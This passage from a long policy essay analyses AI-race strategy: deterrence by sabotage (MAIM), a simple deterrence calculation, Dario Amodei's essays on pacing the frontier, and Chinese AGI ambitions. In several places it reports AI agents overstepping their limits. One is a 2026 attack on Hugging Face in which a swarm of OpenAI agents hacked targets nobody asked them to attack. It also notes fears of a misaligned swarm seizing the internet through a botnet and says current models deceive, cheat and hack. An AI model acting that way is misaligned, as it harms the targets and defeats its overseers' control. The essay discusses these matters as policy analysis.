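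Hendrycks's preferred line, fully automated AI research, only partly solves this. Abecassis expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly, with no obvious jump when people are no longer involved. Dangerous progress is also hard to separate from ordinary progress. A company that trains a model to program better has probably made it better at AI research too, whether or not it meant to. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they can add to them afterwards.

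Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line can be vague and still deter. Laws often forbid people to act unreasonably without defining the word, and people still adjust their behaviour. If a state misjudged the line, it would learn this from small, early acts of sabotage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later gave a similar example. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

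This is a good answer to the claim that deterrence needs an exact threshold. A vague line could well deter a government from openly running thousands of AI researchers with no human involvement. It would do less to deter a gradual approach to that line. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion have arguably begun, because AI agents now do so much of the engineering. If so, developers have already moved some way towards the line without giving anyone a clear occasion to object.

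### Detection

A large data centre is easy to see, but its appearance reveals little about the abilities of the AI inside. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might eventually spread their computing over many sites or hide it underground. Abecassis objects that waiting for automated research to begin means reacting at the last possible moment, perhaps too late if AI then improves itself quickly.

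Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act. If it were faster, they say, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier line.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see that activity. A state could instead threaten property unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival lets inspectors in, but Abecassis calls this apparently unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

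Ordinary spying is more promising. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already have the job of watching rivals' technology and need little encouragement to watch AI. Security at most laboratories is poor, so China could probably learn a good deal about an American project without inspections. But even with excellent spies in the laboratory, China might not believe that the project threatened it. Delaney notes that doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States.

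### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, in which a state threatens to make the forbidden project fail, from deterrence by punishment, in which it threatens to do so much harm elsewhere that success wouldn't be worth it. Denial is usually more stable because the threat is limited to the project. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but Abecassis doubts that sabotage would achieve it. Developers who discovered interference could return to an earlier version of their model and continue. Even Stuxnet, the best-known case of cyber sabotage, probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it might have reached.

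He also describes tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments during an AI race. The players often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but neither was forced to stop in the games he had seen. He acknowledges that a few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that constant low-level sabotage could become a normal part of a race instead of preventing one.

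Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, went further in a 2025 commentary. They argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeated the point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that the important targets are much more concentrated. The two estimates may differ partly because they assume different goals. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might require hundreds of attacks, while interrupting a recursion might require disabling only the few sites large enough to run it. Attackers would lose that advantage if developers learned to spread the work across many smaller sites.

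Rehman and his co-authors also asked why the threat would make a state stop. A state loses its project if it stops, and loses roughly the same thing if it continues and a rival destroys the project, so it might as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even against a government determined to continue. It would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. These are real benefits, but they would only slow a race, and the original claim was that the threat would prevent one.

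A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay offers a better defence, arguing that the gap between American and Chinese AI is the threat to China. An attack that only delays the Americans may therefore be enough if China catches up in the meantime. By this reasoning, even stealing the American model would help. The argument addresses the fear of domination but not the fear of losing control, because two countries with equally advanced AI can both build systems that neither can control.

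### Whether anyone would dare

In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the first Trump administration suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite this as a reason for China not to attack an American AI project. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that vague threats can deter. But the example supports Hendrycks's critics at least as much, because if such threats deter China from attacking the power grid, they should also deter it from cutting off a data centre's power, which is one of the forms of sabotage he recommends.

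He could answer that China would act secretly. The United States can't easily retaliate if it doesn't know whom to blame, or whether anyone attacked at all. This makes covert sabotage the most credible kind, but it is also the kind most likely to cause only a delay. An open attack might do more damage, but a government would need much more courage to order it.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would see such an attack as legitimate. Training an AI is normal business today, and firing missiles at a data centre is far outside what countries accept in peacetime. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power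 going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that an obvious intelligence explosion might frighten a government just as much.

Two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, asked when a state might go to war to stop AGI from changing the balance of power, though they did not set out to assess MAIM. Their 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considers how large and lasting the change would be, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring and whether leaders thought conflict was coming anyway. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is improbable in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on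 AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

That finding fits poorly with MAIM, which relies on the country that is behind to restrain the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger is that a leader which already has AGI attacks a country about to catch up. The threat of such an attack would not stop the leader from building AGI first.

In their analysis, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in *Import AI 430* that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could therefore make war more likely, although keeping them ignorant sounds indefensible. This dilemma is unavoidable for MAIM, because states won't deter one another from building superintelligence until they believe it would be decisive.

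### Whether restraint would be safe

A threat to attack a state if it continues works only if the state believes its rival will leave it alone if it stops. MAIM offers some assurance, because it aims the threat at a recursion and would spare ordinary AI development. But an attacker could mistake one for the other. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that both powers would study each other's laboratories with near paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

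Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that faulty intelligence could start a war even without MAIM. But a government that publicly declares certain AI projects to be legitimate targets weakens the present rule against attacking them, which makes it easier for that government to attack a project it has misjudged.

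Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to support the promise with better intelligence, continued investment and much greater resilience to attacks and accidents. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. David Frelinger and Mueller develop a related idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They recommend making AI more resilient, without disrupting American progress, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking.

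These proposals require governments to disperse and protect their data centres, while Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection as a sign of aggression. The two sides disagree because they expect AI to develop differently. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge over many steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would offer total power. In that case, threatening sabotage risks war for little benefit. But if a sudden recursion is possible, a government would run it in a well-protected data centre.

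Each side also needs assurance about what the other is building. China gains nothing by holding back if the United States continues in secret and wins. Delaney considers whether the United States could at least promise not to use such a victory to overthrow the Chinese government, perhaps by training its AI to refuse to help. He doubts that a country could bind itself so firmly in advance, or that the United States would want to.

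### An illustrative calculation

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these requirements combine. Suppose a government gains G if it completes a superintelligence project and loses K if a rival sabotages it. K includes the wasted money and any wider damage. If the government doesn't start the project, it gains and loses nothing.

Let m be the chance that the project ends in sabotage. This requires a rival to detect the project, attack it and succeed, so:

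m = chance of detection × chance of a strike × chance of success

The second and third chances are each conditional on the previous step having happened. The government expects to gain (1 − m)G and lose mK, so building is worthwhile if (1 − m)G is greater than mK.

| Threat | Detection | Strike | Success | m | Building pays if G exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.27K |
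| Strong | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 2.2K |
| Covert sabotage only | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.34K |
| Open attack only | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.21K |

None of the chances in the weak case looks hopeless, but multiplied together they leave the builder with a 79% chance of success, so it would go ahead even if the penalty were three times the prize. The last two rows show why deterrence needs both willingness and effectiveness. A rival deters little if it readily attempts ineffective sabotage, or if it has an excellent weapon that it probably won't use. An open attack might carry a larger penalty, which would help somewhat, but the table keeps K the same.

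Abecassis also worries that G could be many times K if a government believed that superintelligence would bring permanent security and global dominance. At ten times K, m would have to exceed 0.91, so each of the three steps would need a probability of about 97%. The only other remedy would be to increase K by threatening much more than the AI project, which would turn denial into punishment and make war more likely. Abecassis allows that risk-averse leaders might be easier to deter than this arithmetic suggests, since they may refuse a gamble that is favourable on average. Frightened or ambitious leaders might accept one that is unfavourable.

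The threat is weaker still if sabotage only delays the builder. Suppose sabotage succeeds in the strong-threat case, but the builder recovers and still gets half the prize. Building is then worthwhile once G exceeds about 1.04K, less than half the previous threshold.

Without assurance, a fairly small doubt about the rival can undo a threat that would otherwise work. In the model, a government facing the strong threat with a prize of 2K expects to lose about 0.05K by building, so it holds back. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival will build superintelligence if the government holds back, which would lose it 2K, and that building would remove this danger. The expected loss from holding back is then 0.2K, so building becomes the better choice.

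Fear of losing control has the opposite effect because it reduces G. A government convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares would consider G negative, so it wouldn't need deterring. Deterrence matters for governments that fear one another more than they fear the technology.

Delaney has put probabilities on a related argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack seriously enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but he had earlier called the idea unlikely to work, and 25% is too high for a government planning a race to ignore.

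### Evidence from what states have done

In April 2025, Abecassis asked why governments, apart from restricting exports, weren't already threatening or carrying out sabotage to stop AI progress. Mazarr, writing later, thought neither the United States nor China yet felt it was approaching a decisive moment. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. By most accounts, Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

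China's apparent calm doesn't refute Hendrycks, because he was making a forecast. But that forecast depends on China changing its mind, which may not happen before a recursion starts.

A country at war may strike a data centre because it serves the enemy's army or economy. Such a strike would show that the building was vulnerable and the attacker willing, but not that a state would attack in peacetime to stop AI research. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

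The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates Wildeford and Delaney's warning that AI systems could launch attacks that are hard to trace to any government, but it isn't an example of MAIM because OpenAI's own agents carried it out. Covert sabotage is hard to count because a spoiled training run may look like an ordinary technical failure, so the lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A government that demanded that a rival end a particular project, and disrupted the project when the rival refused, would be much better evidence for MAIM.

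### Would successful deterrence be a halt?

If the threats worked and no country attempted a recursion, the result would resemble a halt in one important way, since nobody would be building superintelligence. The comparison below uses the MIRI treaty as the example of a halt.

| | Deterrence under MAIM | The MIRI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | A full-speed recursion or another bid for dominance | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards more capable general-purpose AI |
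| Who verifies | Each state's own spies, with inspectors later if rivals agree | American and Chinese inspectors, supported by intelligence agencies |
| How long it lasts | "Some years", while AI projects remain vulnerable | No end date, and possibly decades |
| What happens below the red line | Companies keep training and selling better models | Existing models stay in use, and larger permitted training runs need approval |
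| How it ends | A verified agreement or a jointly supervised recursion, unless a breakout or war comes first | Reliable alignment methods and strong controls on misuse, unless members withdraw |

Deterrence would halt the development of superintelligence but not of more capable frontier AI. Developers could continue up to the red line, and the step from permitted research to a forbidden recursion would get shorter every year, leaving governments less time to notice that a rival had taken that step.

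Better algorithms and hardware would also make the forbidden project easier to hide. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that deterrence could slow AI but probably couldn't stop it permanently. States can threaten large data centres, but progress in algorithms and hardware doesn't depend on any particular building, so developers may eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without a large data centre.

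By Scher and colleagues' figure for past progress, the computing needed for a given ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continues, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 410 in five years. They weren't sure that inspectors could find even a cluster of 1,000 chips. Their treaty restricts research on algorithms for this reason, but MAIM has no comparable rule.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the delay could still give researchers more time to work on alignment and governments more time to prepare. They find deterrence most worth considering if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe, or a rival's complete dominance, is close. But they worry that deterrence would become more dangerous over time. If AI made computer systems very hard to break into, states would lose the milder forms of sabotage and might be able to threaten only missile strikes. MAIM would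 also restrain leaders only if they all believed in it, and one government that hadn't understood the threat could start a crisis.

Deterrence might also affect alignment. States would want AI that strongly favoured them and could outmanoeuvre a powerful enemy, so they might train systems that were readier to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility but don't settle it, because states would train AI to serve their own interests with or without deterrence. They can't say whether deterrence would increase or reduce the danger from misaligned AI, or whether it would be more likely than a race to end in nuclear war.

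### Threats in support of a treaty

The two approaches overlap because both combine rules with threats. Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium in Time in 2023, two years before MAIM was proposed, and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The MIRI treaty permits force as a last resort. MIRI would have states agree on the rules first, while Hendrycks and Khoja see the threats as a way to build towards an enforceable agreement.

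A treaty would fix some of the weaknesses critics find in MAIM. It could define the red line in numbers, put inspectors in data centres and give complying states some assurance that others were complying too. In the model above, this would raise the chance of detection and reduce what a state loses by holding back. The threat of sabotage would serve as the treaty's penalty, though it would still be difficult to use against a nuclear power.

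Abecassis recommends combining them by moving the red line much earlier. States would use threats to prevent rivals from making advanced AI chips, or from gathering enough of them in one place to train frontier models. Chip factories and large clusters are far easier to monitor than a laboratory's progress in automating its research, and if an attack on them failed, there would be more time to try again. Moving the line would also delay or prevent some of the benefits of advanced AI. Deterrence would then amount to a halt, and governments that rejected a halt would have the same reasons to reject this kind of deterrence.

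The American government might refuse even the milder version. Wildeford and Delaney point out that accepting MAIM would mean preserving today's balance of power and giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic. The government could instead threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and conceal its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would also end any mutual vulnerability, because China would have every reason to do the same.

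Delaney thinks that how long deterrence lasts depends on verification. If neither country can tell whether the other is complying, each has a reason to defect first, but if both can tell, an arrangement that began with threats might last for years. He recommends research on verification whatever governments think of MAIM, because they would need verification tools for any agreement to pause or limit AI.

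## Dario Amodei's essays: from a democratic lead to a slower frontier

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, though he was no less worried about China and still opposed a halt. His essays therefore help show which beliefs have to change before someone who favours a race will accept a slowdown.

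### The entente

Amodei first described his "entente" strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good that AI could do. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it, which Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the offer than competing.

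Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI, and he means something more capable. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Aschenbrenner also wants an alliance of democracies with a lead over China, but he differs from Amodei mainly on who would build the AI. He expects the leading laboratories to merge into a government project, whereas Amodei would leave them as competing companies. In January 2026 Amodei wanted a common legal framework of regulation and industry standards to manage the race between them. This avoids giving one government direct control of the most powerful AI, but it leaves American companies under pressure from one another.

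Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied within weeks in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He argues that nobody knows how to control the AI that the coalition would be racing to build, so the contest is a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either one finishes. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's case against racing, this objection is weaker if the AI is likely to be controllable, and Amodei is more hopeful about that.

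The magazine Current Affairs called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". His entente strategy depends on adversaries eventually accepting a bargain from a coalition that has just gained military superiority over them, and they might instead try harder to catch up.

### Why he rejected stopping

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. Some people concluded that export controls on chips had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that companies spend whatever they save through efficiency on training smarter models, so the number of chips still matters. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

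He described two possible worlds. If China obtained those chips, both powers would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would be alone at the frontier, at least for a time, and might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI. Amodei didn't discuss stopping. In a footnote, he wrote that everyone should share the benefits in science and medicine, and that the aim was to prevent military dominance.

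A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a halt. This argument, like other objections to a one-sided halt, is much weaker against a verified halt such as the one in the MIRI treaty.

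Amodei did leave room for "a slight moderation". If the democracies denied China chips, they would have a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a country can use part of its lead for safety. Amodei expected the buffer to last only a few years because China would eventually make its own chips.

Amodei's forecast had hardly changed. He wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away and that there was a very strong chance it would arrive within the next few. He listed the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power. He considered misalignment a real danger but did not think theory alone showed it was probable, and he thought humanity's odds were good. He added that much stronger action might eventually be justified, but only with better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

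### The company's own rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. A rewritten policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, omits that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

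The condition applies the case for racing to a single company. If a less careful rival is close behind, a pause lets that rival take the lead and may not make anyone safer. But under this rule Anthropic wouldn't pause when the race is close, which is when companies are most likely to cut corners. If every laboratory adopted the rule and several were equally advanced, none of those laboratories would pause, however worrying their models were.

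In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei had also given a reason unrelated to rivals, writing that Anthropic's experience with the policy had shown how easily a company could draw lines that later looked silly. That is a good argument for flexible safety rules, but not for making the decision to pause depend on a competitor's progress.

Export controls can't solve this problem, because the competitor may be another American company, such as OpenAI. A company that wants to slow down without falling behind needs an agreement with its American rivals, and Amodei asked for one seven months later.

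### Pacing the frontier

Amodei's tone had already changed by June 2026, when he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities threatened banks and infrastructure. But his strategy was much the same. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he still wanted a democratic coalition to share supply chains and deny them to adversaries. In July, employees of frontier laboratories published an open letter asking for the ability to pace AI development, and he borrowed their phrase for his next essay.

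In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

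He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
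- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors can't normally make such agreements, so Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition for an agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

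Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them.

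Experiments by Chen and colleagues support him on this, since their agents found useful training methods with existing models. He is less convincing about 2023, because governments could have used a pause then to learn how to track chips and inspect data centres, and neither task requires a model capable of deception.

### What changed and what didn't

Amodei changed his mind about the danger and about the value of having more time. In January he was waiting for concrete evidence, and the Hugging Face attack provided some. He also became somewhat more hopeful about international cooperation on AI. He had been sceptical of most of it in January, though he saw some chance of cooperation over biological weapons, but by September he wanted governments to attempt much more.

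Amodei's view of China stayed the same. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper stating that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI". In September he still wanted restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports these as conditions for a slowdown that wouldn't let China overtake. The September plan is therefore mostly an expanded version of the January one, with the democracies using more of their lead to slow down because the danger seems closer.

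The lead may not be large enough. Suppose American companies worked at half their usual pace for two years. They would have an extra year to make the same progress, but a rival that kept up its pace would gain a year on them. In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's model to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. If the gap were still that small, China would be ahead at the end of the two years.

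Amodei could answer that a chip shortage would slow China down too, and that Chinese companies would learn less from American models that improved more slowly and were harder to copy. Without those effects, a slowdown of "a year or two" requires either a longer lead or China's participation.

Some critics doubt that he can get both. A commentator in The New Indian Express cites a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. The commentator thinks Amodei is planning for this case. In the model, greater fear of catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but a smaller supply of chips does not. By this reasoning, sharing evidence of danger with Beijing would do more than export controls to prevent a sprint, though the controls might still keep one from succeeding.

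In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci finds it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate. He suggests starting from what each side stands to lose. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times did take the proposal as hostile, calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony.

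In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead would involve, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it.

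### Slower is not stopped

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would keep training more capable models, but would take longer to make each one safe and would let outsiders confirm that they had done so. The MIRI treaty would instead bar them from training any model above a fixed limit until researchers had solved alignment. Amodei's slowdown can therefore begin before China agrees to anything, as long as the lead lasts, but it offers much less protection than the treaty if alignment takes decades.

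A rate of progress is also harder to check than a ceiling. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI is SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. Evaluators embedded in Anthropic or OpenAI could see more, but they could verify a global limit only if China admitted them too.

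In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limits would restrict by law roughly what Hendrycks and his co-authors want to deter by sabotage. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with a plan for China whose highest level is a full pause. He gave three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe the last of these.

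The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that carelessness could make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts that good practice and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence. If Amodei is wrong about this, his other two reasons for continuing become much weaker.

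### Who agreed, and who benefits

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit embedded evaluators as well. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk didn't expect research to slow. He suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public. That would reduce misuse, but a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, the process that worries Amodei most. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

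Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can delay a model on its own, but not that companies will keep doing so when they would lose their competitive position.

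President Trump rejected the slowdown. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In reply, the newspaper cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. But later that month Trump's government set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small part of Amodei's third step.

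Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, asks why anyone should let Amodei decide the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. A general slowdown could help preserve its position. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) remarks that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay the share offering.

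Amodei's interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and other people can check his evidence about the Hugging Face attack. His interest is a better reason to doubt that Anthropic should keep building, a belief he has never given up. He defends this belief with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

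Karpf's objection to the evaluators is more practical. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. The legislation Amodei proposed in November could supply those penalties, but only if Congress passed it and the administration was willing to enforce it.

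## Is China racing to superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei oppose a halt partly because they expect China to continue, and a member of the US-China Commission defended its proposed AGI programme by claiming that China was already racing. But people use the word "race" for at least four different claims, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for the others:

- Chinese companies are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. Their leaders' statements are relevant, but how they spend their money is better evidence.
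- The Chinese government directs and pays for that effort. Signs of this would include official targets, public money for the largest training runs, and orders that concentrate chips and researchers in a few laboratories.
- China competes with the United States in ordinary AI. Sales, downloads, industrial policy and military purchases all bear on this.
- China could catch up if it tried. This depends on its chips, money and researchers, and on how far behind its best models are.

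A country is racing, in the sense of deliberate state policy, only if its government is aiming at AGI or superintelligence. The ambitions of Chinese companies therefore don't prove that the Chinese government is racing, just as OpenAI's pursuit of AGI since its early years never proved that the US government was.

### What the companies want

On 24 September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech called "The Path Toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). According to ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter about China and technology, this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. In the translation published as Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu said that AGI appeared inevitable and was only a beginning. He expected that AI would eventually build its own training systems and improve its own design, and that technology would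 then advance faster than anyone could imagine. This resembles Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion, except that Wu was optimistic about living with superintelligence and didn't discuss losing control of it.

A year later, Alibaba (2026) claimed some progress towards self-improvement. Its Qwen3.8-Max model spent a month running experiments, checking data and diagnosing errors. After 33 rounds, its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba called the runs fully automated, but Wu more cautiously described human involvement as limited, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). The company announced the result at its own promotional conference. The work involved further training of an existing model, which is a long way from designing a successor, but it is a small step towards the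 recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to deter.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, seems even more committed to AGI. In May 2026 his company raised 50 billion yuan in its first round of outside funding. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* is a translation of a leaked account of his meeting with investors. In it, Liang says that each new model should first of all help DeepSeek build the next one, because this is the fastest route to AGI. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but thinks progress may accelerate as AI does more of the research.

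Liang hasn't confirmed the transcript, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he was so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round. That reaction suggests that much of the transcript is genuine. He also put up 40% of the May round himself, about 20 billion yuan ($2.7 billion), which is better evidence of his intentions than anything he told investors.

Liang wants AGI, but he doesn't seem to be hurrying to beat the Americans to it. He told the investors that his researchers rarely work overtime and spend about half their time on projects they choose themselves. ChinaTalk remarks that he doesn't sound as if he is racing against time. It also notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours.

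Other Chinese developers have similar aims. In January 2026 several met in Beijing at the AGI-Next summit, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates in part. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said that AGI was worth pursuing because it required long-term effort. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, quoted his company's model, Kimi, on why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi's answer was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear mustn't stop progress. A treaty to stop AI would evidently have opponents in Chinese industry as well as in Silicon Valley.

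### What the government wants

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. The target was ambitious, but a country can lead in AI by having the best factories, cameras and cars, without building superintelligence. The plan also came years before language models made AGI look close.

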